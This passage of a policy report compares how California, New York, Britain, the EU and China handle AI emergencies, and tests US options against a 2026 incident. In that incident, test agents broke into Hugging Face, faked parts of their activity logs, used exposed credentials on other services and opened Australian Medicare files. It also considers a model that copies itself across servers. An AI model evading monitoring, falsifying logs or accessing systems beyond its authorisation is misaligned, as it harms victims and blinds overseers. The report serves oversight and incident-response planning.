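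- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is one of the law's more useful requirements for emergency planners, because the public may never have seen some of the riskiest models. Members of the public can report incidents too. Both kinds of report go through a portal that Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

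SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but doesn't give it the power to order a shutdown. The law doesn't set up a team of model testers either. Cal OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report about carrying out SB 53, before joining the office.

The Hugging Face attack was the first big test of this arrangement. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in Cal OES's homeland security division, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that lawmakers hadn't intended every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable.

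Cal OES's reading is defensible but not obviously right. Three of the four categories require physical or catastrophic harm, and no one has reported any from the attack. The fourth, which covers deception, fits more closely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs during an internal test. The exemption might not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than to bring out deception. The dispute would then be over whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which an office with its own testers would be better able to judge.

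It is also hard to say whether the reporting system works in general. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying. Cal OES's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The annual report will contain only anonymous, combined information. If it lists no incidents, the models could have been safe, companies could have failed to report incidents, or the reporting threshold could have been too high.

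So far the state has responded to the attack mainly through the courts. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and sued OpenAI in November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI itself had asked in August for a stronger law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported.

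In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency proposed a stronger system, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and an emergency shutdown power. CalMatters reports that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers of large systems would have to show they could shut their models down, and the state could step in if a company refused to act.

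Under a California proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to order an emergency shutdown of an AI model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu Agency. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress has no comparable rule for ending an order.

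Cal OES would investigate after every shutdown and update the state's safety guidance. That works well if another official orders the shutdown, but if Cal OES ordered it, the office would be reviewing its own decision.

The technical judgement would come mostly from outside the government. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. One requires auditors to register with the state, and the other creates a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Neither requires developers to be audited. The November proposals would make these organisations' checks compulsory and require the organisations to give regulators their unredacted findings.

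This would spare Cal OES from having to compete with AI companies for staff, but the auditors may not want to offend their customers. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The proposals suggest officials could assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose. Even then, the state would need somebody on duty at night who could understand an auditor's warning.

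None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and a shutdown power.

### New York

New York did the opposite and moved incident reports away from an emergency office. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, required large developers to report safety incidents to both the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Both versions set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

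Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had pressed for text closer to California's SB 53. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the result as nearly identical to that law, though stricter in some respects. For example, repeated violations can cost a company up to $3 million, compared with up to $1 million in California.

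The financial regulator was likely chosen because it already does similar work. The choice can't have been copied from California, which uses its emergency office. Since 2017 the regulator has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It also employs examiners who visit companies, and it funds its work by charging the industries it supervises. A financial regulator gets to know companies' weaknesses because it deals with the same ones every year, while an emergency agency deals with a company mostly when something has gone wrong.

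This makes the new office a good place to supervise developers but a doubtful place to run an emergency. If a model disabled hospitals in Buffalo, the financial regulator would have to call the state's emergency division, which the first version of the act had listed as a recipient of reports. The state could easily fix this by requiring the regulator to forward urgent reports within an hour.

The amendments also dropped the original act's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original act had counted some near misses as safety incidents, such as a model acting without a user's request in a way that clearly increased the risk of critical harm. If the final act's definition of an incident follows California's as closely as the rest of the text does, New York will get reports sooner than California but may miss the same events California does.

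### Britain

Britain has the clearest separation between testing AI models and running emergencies. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models with their developers' agreement, much as CAISI does. It isn't a regulator and can't order a company to withdraw a model or hand one over.

The UK uses the same general system for emergencies whatever their cause. For each kind of risk, one "lead government department" plans in advance and directs the response. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates the departments and brings ministers and officials together in its crisis committee, COBR. If it isn't clear who should lead, the centre of government decides. The technology department would naturally lead if a model escaped from a laboratory, but the health department would probably lead if the main effect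 was on hospitals.

Technical advice would also come from more than one body. The institute could examine the model, while the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, would help the owners of any networks the model had entered. Britain has no frontier AI law like California's, so a developer whose model escaped would have no general duty to tell the institute. The developer might have to report the incident under other laws, for example if personal data leaked.

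The WannaCry attack disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. It shows that even a country with a settled rule about lead departments can lose time if hospitals don't know whom to call. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but hadn't tested it with local organisations. At first it wasn't clear who should lead within the health service, and hospitals reported the attack to several bodies.

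UK ministers have a broad emergency power that could apply to an AI system. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. These could probably include an order to switch off a data centre. The act allows them only when existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days at most, although the government can make new ones. Governments have been very reluctant to use this power, and even for COVID-19 they passed a separate law instead.

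In 2026 some MPs took a more direct route and proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down. This has a big advantage over a power aimed at developers, because a minister could still act if the developer had lost control of the model. If thieves ran a stolen model on rented computers in Britain, for example, the minister could order the data centre's owner to act. But a data centre may host thousands of customers, and shutting it all down to stop one model could disrupt an unrelated bank or hospital. The power would therefore need a way to isolate particular machines first.

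### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, put its AI Office in charge of overseeing the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, adds specific deadlines. Zhang and colleagues note that a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report.

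Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the developer to reduce a risk, limit the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so the office doesn't have to rely entirely on the developer's account.

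Restricting market access can work quickly when a cooperative company runs the model as an online service. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day, without the authority having to send anyone to a data centre. It restored the service four weeks later, after making changes.

The AI Office's normal procedure is slower. It would usually gather evidence and talk to the developer before asking for a recall, and the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond. The law allows the Commission to shorten this in urgent cases. But the office was set up to supervise companies and is used to taking months, so it would need practice before it could use the exception within a few hours.

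Apart from the problem of speed, the EU's market restrictions fit misuse of a public service much better than loss of control. A model that has copied itself to a stranger's server isn't on the market, so a recall won't remove it. If the model is still running in a laboratory in California, the developer could block every European customer without making anyone in Europe safer from it. For an escaped model, the EU would depend on national governments, which have the police, the network defenders and most of the legal powers over data centres on their territory. The Commission also runs a 24-hour crisis centre, but it coordinates disaster aid and is separate from the AI Office.

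### China

China has put AI emergencies into a system it already uses for floods and epidemics. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, data security and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. Other evidence supports this reading, including a government-backed framework from September 2025 that warns about loss of control. Still, one entry in a long list shows only that officials want the risk watched, and it contains no instructions for companies.

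China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: preventing and preparing for it, watching for signs and issuing warnings, limiting the harm and rescuing people, and rebuilding. Local governments lead on smaller emergencies and the State Council, China's cabinet, takes charge of the most serious, with no separate chain of command for AI.

In September 2025, a technical standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the same four phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese AI rules still mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures for each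 level of danger. Their proposals concentrate on the first two phases, so they would do more to prevent an emergency than to direct the response to one.

China's cyber rules have the shortest reporting deadlines in this comparison. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a serious incident to the police and the agency responsible for their sector within one hour. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. These rules would cover an AI agent breaking into a power company but might not cover a model deceiving its developers in a laboratory, a gap similar to the one in American cyber law.

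The government's powers to act are much broader. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a region to deal with a major public security incident. Before that law existed, the authorities cut most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in July 2009. Restricting network access is a powerful tool against software that spreads through networks, but the Xinjiang shutdown shows how long an emergency measure can last when no independent court can end it.

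The spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 provided an example of how China responds in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators moved quickly to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that attackers could take the agent over, and a state-backed industry alliance told organisations to prepare to shut it down. The response was fast, but it involved several bodies, so China also faces the problem of dividing the work.

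### What carries over to Washington

| Place | Who receives reports | Deadline | Who can order a shutdown | Who supplies technical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk | Nobody under SB 53; the state, under the November 2026 proposals | Cal OES staff now; independent auditors under the proposals |
| New York, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Nobody under the RAISE Act | The same office |
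| Britain | No single body for AI incidents | No general AI deadline | Ministers, through emergency regulations | AI Security Institute; National Cyber Security Centre |
| European Union | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; two or five days for some incidents under the code | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market | AI Office, scientific panel and outside experts |
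| China | Cyberspace Administration, police and sector agencies, for cyber incidents | One to four hours for serious cyber incidents | Government authorities; the State Council for regional network limits | Computer emergency team and other state bodies |

Britain's division of labour would be the easiest to copy. CAISI could test models, as the AI Security Institute does, while a different body directed the response. But a British prime minister can move most responsibilities between ministers without a new act of Parliament, and ministers can make emergency law in a day. An American president has much less freedom to do either, so the United States would have to settle more of the legal powers before an emergency than Britain does.

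California's mixed experience is the most relevant to the choice of DHS. An emergency office can run a reporting system for AI developers, but putting it there did little good because the law's definition left out the most important incident of the year. Congress should worry at least as much about what companies must report as about who receives the reports. A federal law should cover serious near misses, including those that start in a company's own tests, and give developers one number to call in the most urgent cases.

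SB 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, also lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent and aims to deal with catastrophic risk. Even a federal guidance document could qualify. A developer could then satisfy both governments by reporting once, to the federal government. The 15-day deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act matches California's current one, but it would look too slow if the state moved to 48 hours.

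The New York financial regulator's funding model could also help a federal office, since fees from developers would be less exposed to annual budget fights than CISA's funding has been. Congress would have to authorise the fees, and the office would need protection from the influence of the companies that paid them.

The European approach is the least suited to the United States. The EU relies on market access partly because most of the leading developers are based elsewhere. The United States has the developers' laboratories and many of their data centres on its territory, so it can adopt a power that applies directly to the machines. Settling for the weaker power to restrict market access would be a mistake, although such a restriction could still help against a foreign service.

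China's short deadlines and graded severity levels would fit easily into American practice, and the federal government already has a severity scale for cyber incidents. China's broad power to cut communications would not fit, because an American shutdown order would need authority from a specific statute and would have to survive a court challenge.

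## Running a real incident through each arrangement

The attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of the three arrangements because the companies have published most of the dates. It involved a developer, an outside victim and several agencies, and no plan specified which agency should lead.

### Who knew, and when

The main source is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

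| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about a test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
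| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

The victim, Hugging Face, seems to have told the authorities first. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, but didn't name them. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The FBI declined to comment.

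OpenAI's own contacts with the government are harder to date. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it gives no agency or date. The technical report's account of the initial response mentions executives, lawyers, a security firm and the affected companies, but no government agency.

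The White House knew by 23 July, when Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington the following week and expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. On 31 July the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee were still asking Altman for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). It's unclear when CISA or CAISI first heard from either company.

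The date when OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible is also disputed. Two people told Reuters that the company realised this after reading Hugging Face's post of 16 July. OpenAI says it found the evidence on 20 July, and it told Reuters that the story contained several unspecified inaccuracies. The difference matters legally because a duty to report usually starts when a company becomes aware of an incident.

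OpenAI had already detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, and it acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. No one outside the company had a chance to assess those signals at the time.

### Whether the kill switch bill would have applied

The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS order a shutdown after certain kinds of incident, at least two of which resemble this one. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI hadn't intended, and they faked parts of their activity logs, which could count as hiding their actions from a monitor. Nobody has reported deaths or damage anywhere near the bill's thresholds for harm. OpenAI could still argue that the bill's exclusion for structured testing covered the whole episode.

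The company would have a second defence, because the revenue test in the U.S. House of Representatives text counts only what that specific system earned the year before. The research model behind most of the attack was never for sale, and the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was new in 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. Read literally, the bill would cover neither model. CISA or a court might treat all of OpenAI's models as one technology, and CISA could rewrite the definition, but both would be slow during an emergency.

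Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found a similar problem in state law. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident exactly as California does, so it is unclear in all three states whether the attack was reportable. Officials often can't tell whether an event meets such a definition until they have investigated it, but the report is supposed to start the investigation.

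### Three versions of the same fortnight

Each version below keeps the companies' real actions up to 20 July unless an official intervenes. The officials' actions are hypothetical.

| Question | DHS, with the bill in force | CAISI | White House team |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it first hear? | About 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July from the news, or 20 July from OpenAI | 16 July if the FBI passes the report on; otherwise 20 or 21 July |
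| Who can verify? | CISA for the networks; borrowed testers for the model | Its own testers, if OpenAI lets them in | Staff borrowed from CISA, the FBI and CAISI |
| Who may order what? | The secretary may order a shutdown, if the bill applies | Nobody can give OpenAI an order | The president can direct departments but not OpenAI |
| Who tells other victims? | CISA, once OpenAI names them | OpenAI, or CISA if asked | CISA or the FBI |
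| Where does it stall? | On whether the bill covers a test | On access to an unreleased model | On noticing that the event matters |

#### DHS

Suppose Congress had passed the bill, CISA had written the rules under it, and CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting rule was in force. Nobody calls DHS on Saturday 11 July, because OpenAI doesn't know its agents have got out and Hugging Face doesn't yet understand what it is dealing with. CISA hears from Hugging Face by about Thursday 16 July, offers technical help and exchanges information with the FBI.

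DHS could have gained the most time here. Hugging Face's chief executive later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, although the date they found it is not in the public record. If they had the name by 16 July, CISA could have called OpenAI's security team that afternoon and asked it to search the company's systems. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact on 17 July but took three more days to link the incident to OpenAI's agents. The agents were still setting off alarms inside OpenAI on 19 July, so a call on 16 July might have stopped them sooner.

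CISA would need more than a list of phone numbers to do this, because the duty officer would also have to consider that the attack might come from a test run by a well-known American company. Most people would have found that far-fetched before July.

If OpenAI found the link on 20 July, the bill would have given it until 4 August to tell DHS. If it knew earlier, as Reuters' sources say, the deadline would have been 31 July. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made a difference. But the victim had already announced the attack, which made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (CNAS, 2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who argues that companies feel much less pressure to disclose incidents that stay inside their own systems.

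On 21 or 22 July the homeland security secretary consults the Commerce secretary and the intelligence director, and his lawyers argue with OpenAI's lawyers about the testing exclusion. If he wins the argument, he can order OpenAI to shut the models down. OpenAI was already shutting them down. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed.

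That leftover version is a good argument for the inspection that the bill requires after an order. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and had every reason to be thorough, yet it took up to six more days to find and shut down a copy. CISA's inspectors would have depended on OpenAI for a list of what to look for, so they might have missed it too, but they would at least have asked for the list and checked it.

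The bill is less helpful to victims, because its duty to warn users doesn't cover other people whose systems the model has entered. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly. CISA warns hacking victims as part of its normal work, so it could warn these owners quickly if OpenAI gave it their names.

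By the end of July, DHS has a good picture of what happened on Hugging Face's servers, but it can't say whether the model would do the same thing again. It has to borrow CAISI's testers to find out.

#### CAISI

Suppose CAISI ran the function under its existing voluntary agreements. A hacked company calls the police or its cybersecurity contacts, so CAISI would probably learn of the attack from Hugging Face's public post. Its testers might understand the post better than anyone else in government. According to KQED, the attackers carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and CAISI's staff know from their own tests which models could do that. They could call the developers of those models and ask them to check. But if they had never tested OpenAI's research model, their list would leave out the most capable model that might have been involved.

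OpenAI's researchers may well call CAISI first on 20 July, because they already know people there and CAISI can't order them to shut down. The attack began on a Saturday, the alert came on Sunday, and in the first hours of Monday OpenAI's staff were deleting accounts that the agents had created. CAISI has no night desk, so a call at that hour might wait until morning.

CAISI should do best at verification, but the job went to three people whom OpenAI invited in, two from METR and one from Redwood. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was 37 days after OpenAI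 had found the link.

Their terms were narrow. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the signs in May and everything OpenAI did after the attack. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, which are among the things an emergency official would most want to know. Arnold and Llerena's list of unanswered questions includes how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took and how quickly the company warned the people affected.

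METR has since said that investigators in a full inquiry should be able to run every model involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner, and CAISI's testers could plausibly complete it in a few days because some of them already know OpenAI's systems.

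They would still need OpenAI's permission, and the testing agreements might not help, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model. CNAS found no established way for the government's security experts to examine models that companies use only internally. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it gave METR access, but it could have set the same limits as it did for METR.

CAISI was also short of leadership that summer, and Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce secretary on 13 August to ask about it. NIST's director was standing in and would have had to manage the emergency on top of another full-time job.

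In July, OpenAI stopped its models itself. If it had refused to switch them off, CAISI could only have asked someone else to act.

#### The White House

The White House had no AI emergency team in July, but suppose it had one that could form a unified coordination group under the federal cyber plan. The FBI receives Hugging Face's report by 16 July and has to decide whether to pass it to the team. At that point the incident is a contained break-in at a private company by an unknown attacker, with limited data lost and nobody hurt. Officials would probably rate it too low on the government's severity scale to justify a coordination group. The team might therefore not learn of the break-in until 20 or 21 July.

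After that, the interagency body moves fastest. A senior adviser calls Altman within the hour, and the president tells CISA to find other victims and CAISI to examine the model. OpenAI deals with one set of officials. In reality, Altman was expected to meet with three parts of the executive branch and a group of lawmakers a week after the news broke.

The weakness is that the adviser has to take Altman's word for most things in the first few days. On 23 July the adviser would presumably have been told, wrongly, that the whole model family was off. The White House has no inspectors, so it could learn of the mistake only if CISA or CAISI already had people inside the company. The request would also leave less of a record than a formal order, so Congress might struggle to establish later what the president had asked for.

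### What goes wrong whoever leads

Some of the problems in July would have arisen wherever the function was placed. One is that the victim and the developer report to different people. Hugging Face told the FBI about an attack by an unknown agent, and OpenAI later told unnamed authorities about a failed test. Somebody had to realise that these were the same event. According to the public record, the two companies did so by comparing stolen passwords on 20 July, apparently without the government's help.

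More reporting laws could make this worse if each has its own form and deadline. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require only a simple notice at first, and the details later, where a full report would distract engineers from containing the problem. A single notice, copied to every agency with a claim to it, would also spare the developer from explaining the same event several times. Some state laws would make this harder because they restrict what state officials can share from companies' assessments of internal models.

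European law adds the European Commission as another recipient of incident reports. OpenAI filed one over a separate case in which its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Duties under EU law begin only once a model is on the market, so they may not have covered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The case for an exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack.

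Nobody had settled who was in charge, either. The FBI had the criminal case, CISA was responsible for helping victims, and the president's science adviser was monitoring events. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Lieu and Moran proposed giving the shutdown power to DHS, while another bill would have had Commerce accredit outside auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. The two bills could work together only if one of them specified who decides when the new Commerce official and the homeland security secretary disagree.

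### The Medicare files

The attack on Hugging Face became known quickly because the victim noticed it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later.

The result is the same under all three arrangements. DHS, CAISI and the White House know nothing on the first day, or after 72 hours, 15 days or two months, because nobody has reported the incident to them. DHS's operations centre can't act on a report it hasn't received, and CAISI's testers have no reason to look at the model. The president could call Australia's prime minister within minutes, but he has no information to give him.

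The delay runs from the access to the notice, and OpenAI may have discovered the access only partway through, so the delay alone doesn't prove that the company concealed anything. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would do nothing about the weeks before it. The Next Web reports that outside researchers found the German wiki case and that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the EU's AI Office had caught it. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to look for incidents, for instance by searching the records of past tests for signs that an agent had entered someone else's system.

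Existing law does little to help the victim's government. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to DHS but wouldn't require the developer or DHS to tell a foreign government. CISA works closely with its Australian counterpart and would very probably pass on a warning. CAISI would have to find the right contact, and the White House might first weigh the embarrassment to an American company.

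At least one proposal in Congress directly addresses the lack of reporting. Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, a week after the Medicare files were opened and before anyone had heard about them. CNAS says the bill would make disclosure of significant AI risks and incidents mandatory, and argues that such duties should also cover companies' internal models. If a duty like that were in force, the choice between DHS, CAISI and the White House would start to matter in cases like the Australian one.

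### Three harder cases

The July attack left the government room for error because it had ended before the government needed to act, the developer cooperated, and the damage was small. If any of those facts had been different, a different arrangement would have worked best.

| Event | Best | Second | Third | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The July attack as it happened | DHS, narrowly | CAISI | White House | Connecting the victim's report to the developer |
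| A model that is still spreading | DHS if the bill has passed; otherwise the White House | The other of the two | CAISI | Getting many companies to act within hours |
| A model stolen by a foreign state | White House | CAISI | DHS | Acting abroad and knowing what the thieves now have |
| An attack on a power grid | DHS | White House | CAISI | Restoring services and helping people |

DHS ranks slightly ahead in the July case because CISA might have saved four days by calling OpenAI on 16 July. Someone who cares more about the 37-day wait for an independent account could reasonably rank CAISI first.

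#### A model that is still spreading

Suppose the agents had copied a model to rented servers and it was still copying itself when Hugging Face went public. The week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery would then have been disastrous, because a model that doubled its copies daily would have gone from one copy to 128.

The first step is to cut off every copy the developer can reach. With the bill in force and its gaps closed, DHS could order that while CISA started warning the owners of other servers. DHS would need the owners' cooperation or FBI warrants to deal with the copies on those servers. Without the bill, DHS could only ask, and a request from the president carries more weight with a cloud company than one from CISA's acting director. The White House could also put the FBI, CISA and the Pentagon to work at once, which matters if some copies are abroad.

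CAISI is the weakest choice to lead here, but its testers would be essential because server owners can't remove a copy until somebody tells them how to recognise one. A rushed technical judgement would also do more harm in this case than in any of the others, since a wrong description could send hundreds of companies looking for the wrong files.

#### A stolen model

If foreign spies had stolen the research model's weights in July, a shutdown order wouldn't have reached their copy, so the useful measures would have been sanctions, diplomacy, criminal charges and perhaps a military operation against the servers. At least four departments control these measures, and the president would have had to choose between them. If the Pentagon had wanted to destroy the copy while the intelligence agencies wanted to watch who used it, neither the homeland security secretary nor the head of CAISI could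 have settled the disagreement.

Speed matters less here than in the previous case. The model has already been stolen, and a hasty response could reveal to the thieves what the government knows. CAISI moves up to second because officials first need to know what the stolen model can do, and CAISI might have tested it or a closely related model. DHS becomes more important later, when it has to warn likely targets such as hospitals or utilities. A stolen model stays dangerous for as long as it works, so the case needs sustained attention. The White House would be a poor choice only if its staff were too busy to keep following the case after the first week.

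#### An attack on a power grid

Suppose the agents had broken into an electricity company instead of Hugging Face and cut power to a large city. DHS would then clearly be the best of the three placements, even without the authority to order a shutdown. CISA could help the company regain control of its network while FEMA got generators to hospitals, and both could start before anyone knew which model was responsible. The company would also report the incident immediately, because it couldn't overlook a blackout.

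The White House comes second because the Energy secretary can use emergency power over utilities only after the president issues a declaration. The president only has to sign it and doesn't have to run the response. If the attackers were a company's runaway test agents, lawyers might question whether their break-in was a "malicious act" under the grid law. Officials would do better to settle that question before a blackout.

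CAISI is third because most of the early work has little to do with AI. It would be needed if the power failed again after engineers had restored it. The lead agency would then have to find the model and, before stopping it, check whether the hospitals that had just regained power were using the same model to treat patients.

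## Writing the mandate and checking that it works

After choosing where to place the AI emergency function, a government has to write a mandate that tells officials and companies what to do when an emergency starts. In the United States, this would probably require both an executive order and a statute. An executive order can direct federal agencies as soon as the president signs it. A statute takes longer, but it can also bind companies, give courts a role and provide money.

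The White House could also amend its voluntary accord with AI companies, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page, to include a promise to call a government hotline. But only the six companies that signed would make that promise, and they could drop it.

### What counts as an emergency and who declares it

A mandate can define an emergency by the damage done, by the AI system's behaviour or by an official's judgement. A damage threshold is the easiest to defend in court, but it takes effect too late for a model that is still spreading. A behavioural definition lets officials act sooner, but it also covers some trivial events, as the one in H.R. 9917 does. Relying on an official's judgement is the most flexible option and the easiest to abuse.

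The government already has a behavioural definition it could adapt. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's controls. The practices cover training and evaluation, so the definition fits the Hugging Face attack, which the AI Kill Switch Act might miss because it excludes structured testing. But the definition leaves out actions an attacker directed, so a mandate would need to add misuse and stolen weights.

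A mandate with two emergency levels would work better than a mandate with one. An "alert" could begin with credible evidence of a control incident, theft or dangerous misuse, and would require only that the developer keep its logs and let testers in. An "emergency" would need evidence of likely serious harm, and would allow binding orders. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets the homeland security secretary issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the section on what companies must be able to do. A mandate should allow short orders on the basis of a credible risk, because waiting for the incident gives up most of the benefit of an early warning.

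The president has the most authority to declare an emergency but is the hardest person to reach. A department secretary is easier to reach, and Congress can question the secretary afterwards. A duty officer would be quickest, but the Constitution requires anyone who exercises significant federal authority to hold a properly created office, so an analyst on night duty couldn't sign a shutdown order. The best compromise is probably to let the duty officer declare an alert but require a secretary to declare an emergency. The mandate should also name two substitutes for each official, in case a post is vacant or its holder can't be reached.

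### Who leads and when the lead changes

Having one agency lead from the first call to the final report would avoid a handover, but the people who are good at finding copies of a model are rarely good at getting generators to hospitals. The alternative is to keep one agency in overall charge and have it choose different people to lead at different stages. Testers and network defenders would lead while the model was active, and disaster managers would take over once its effects became the main problem.

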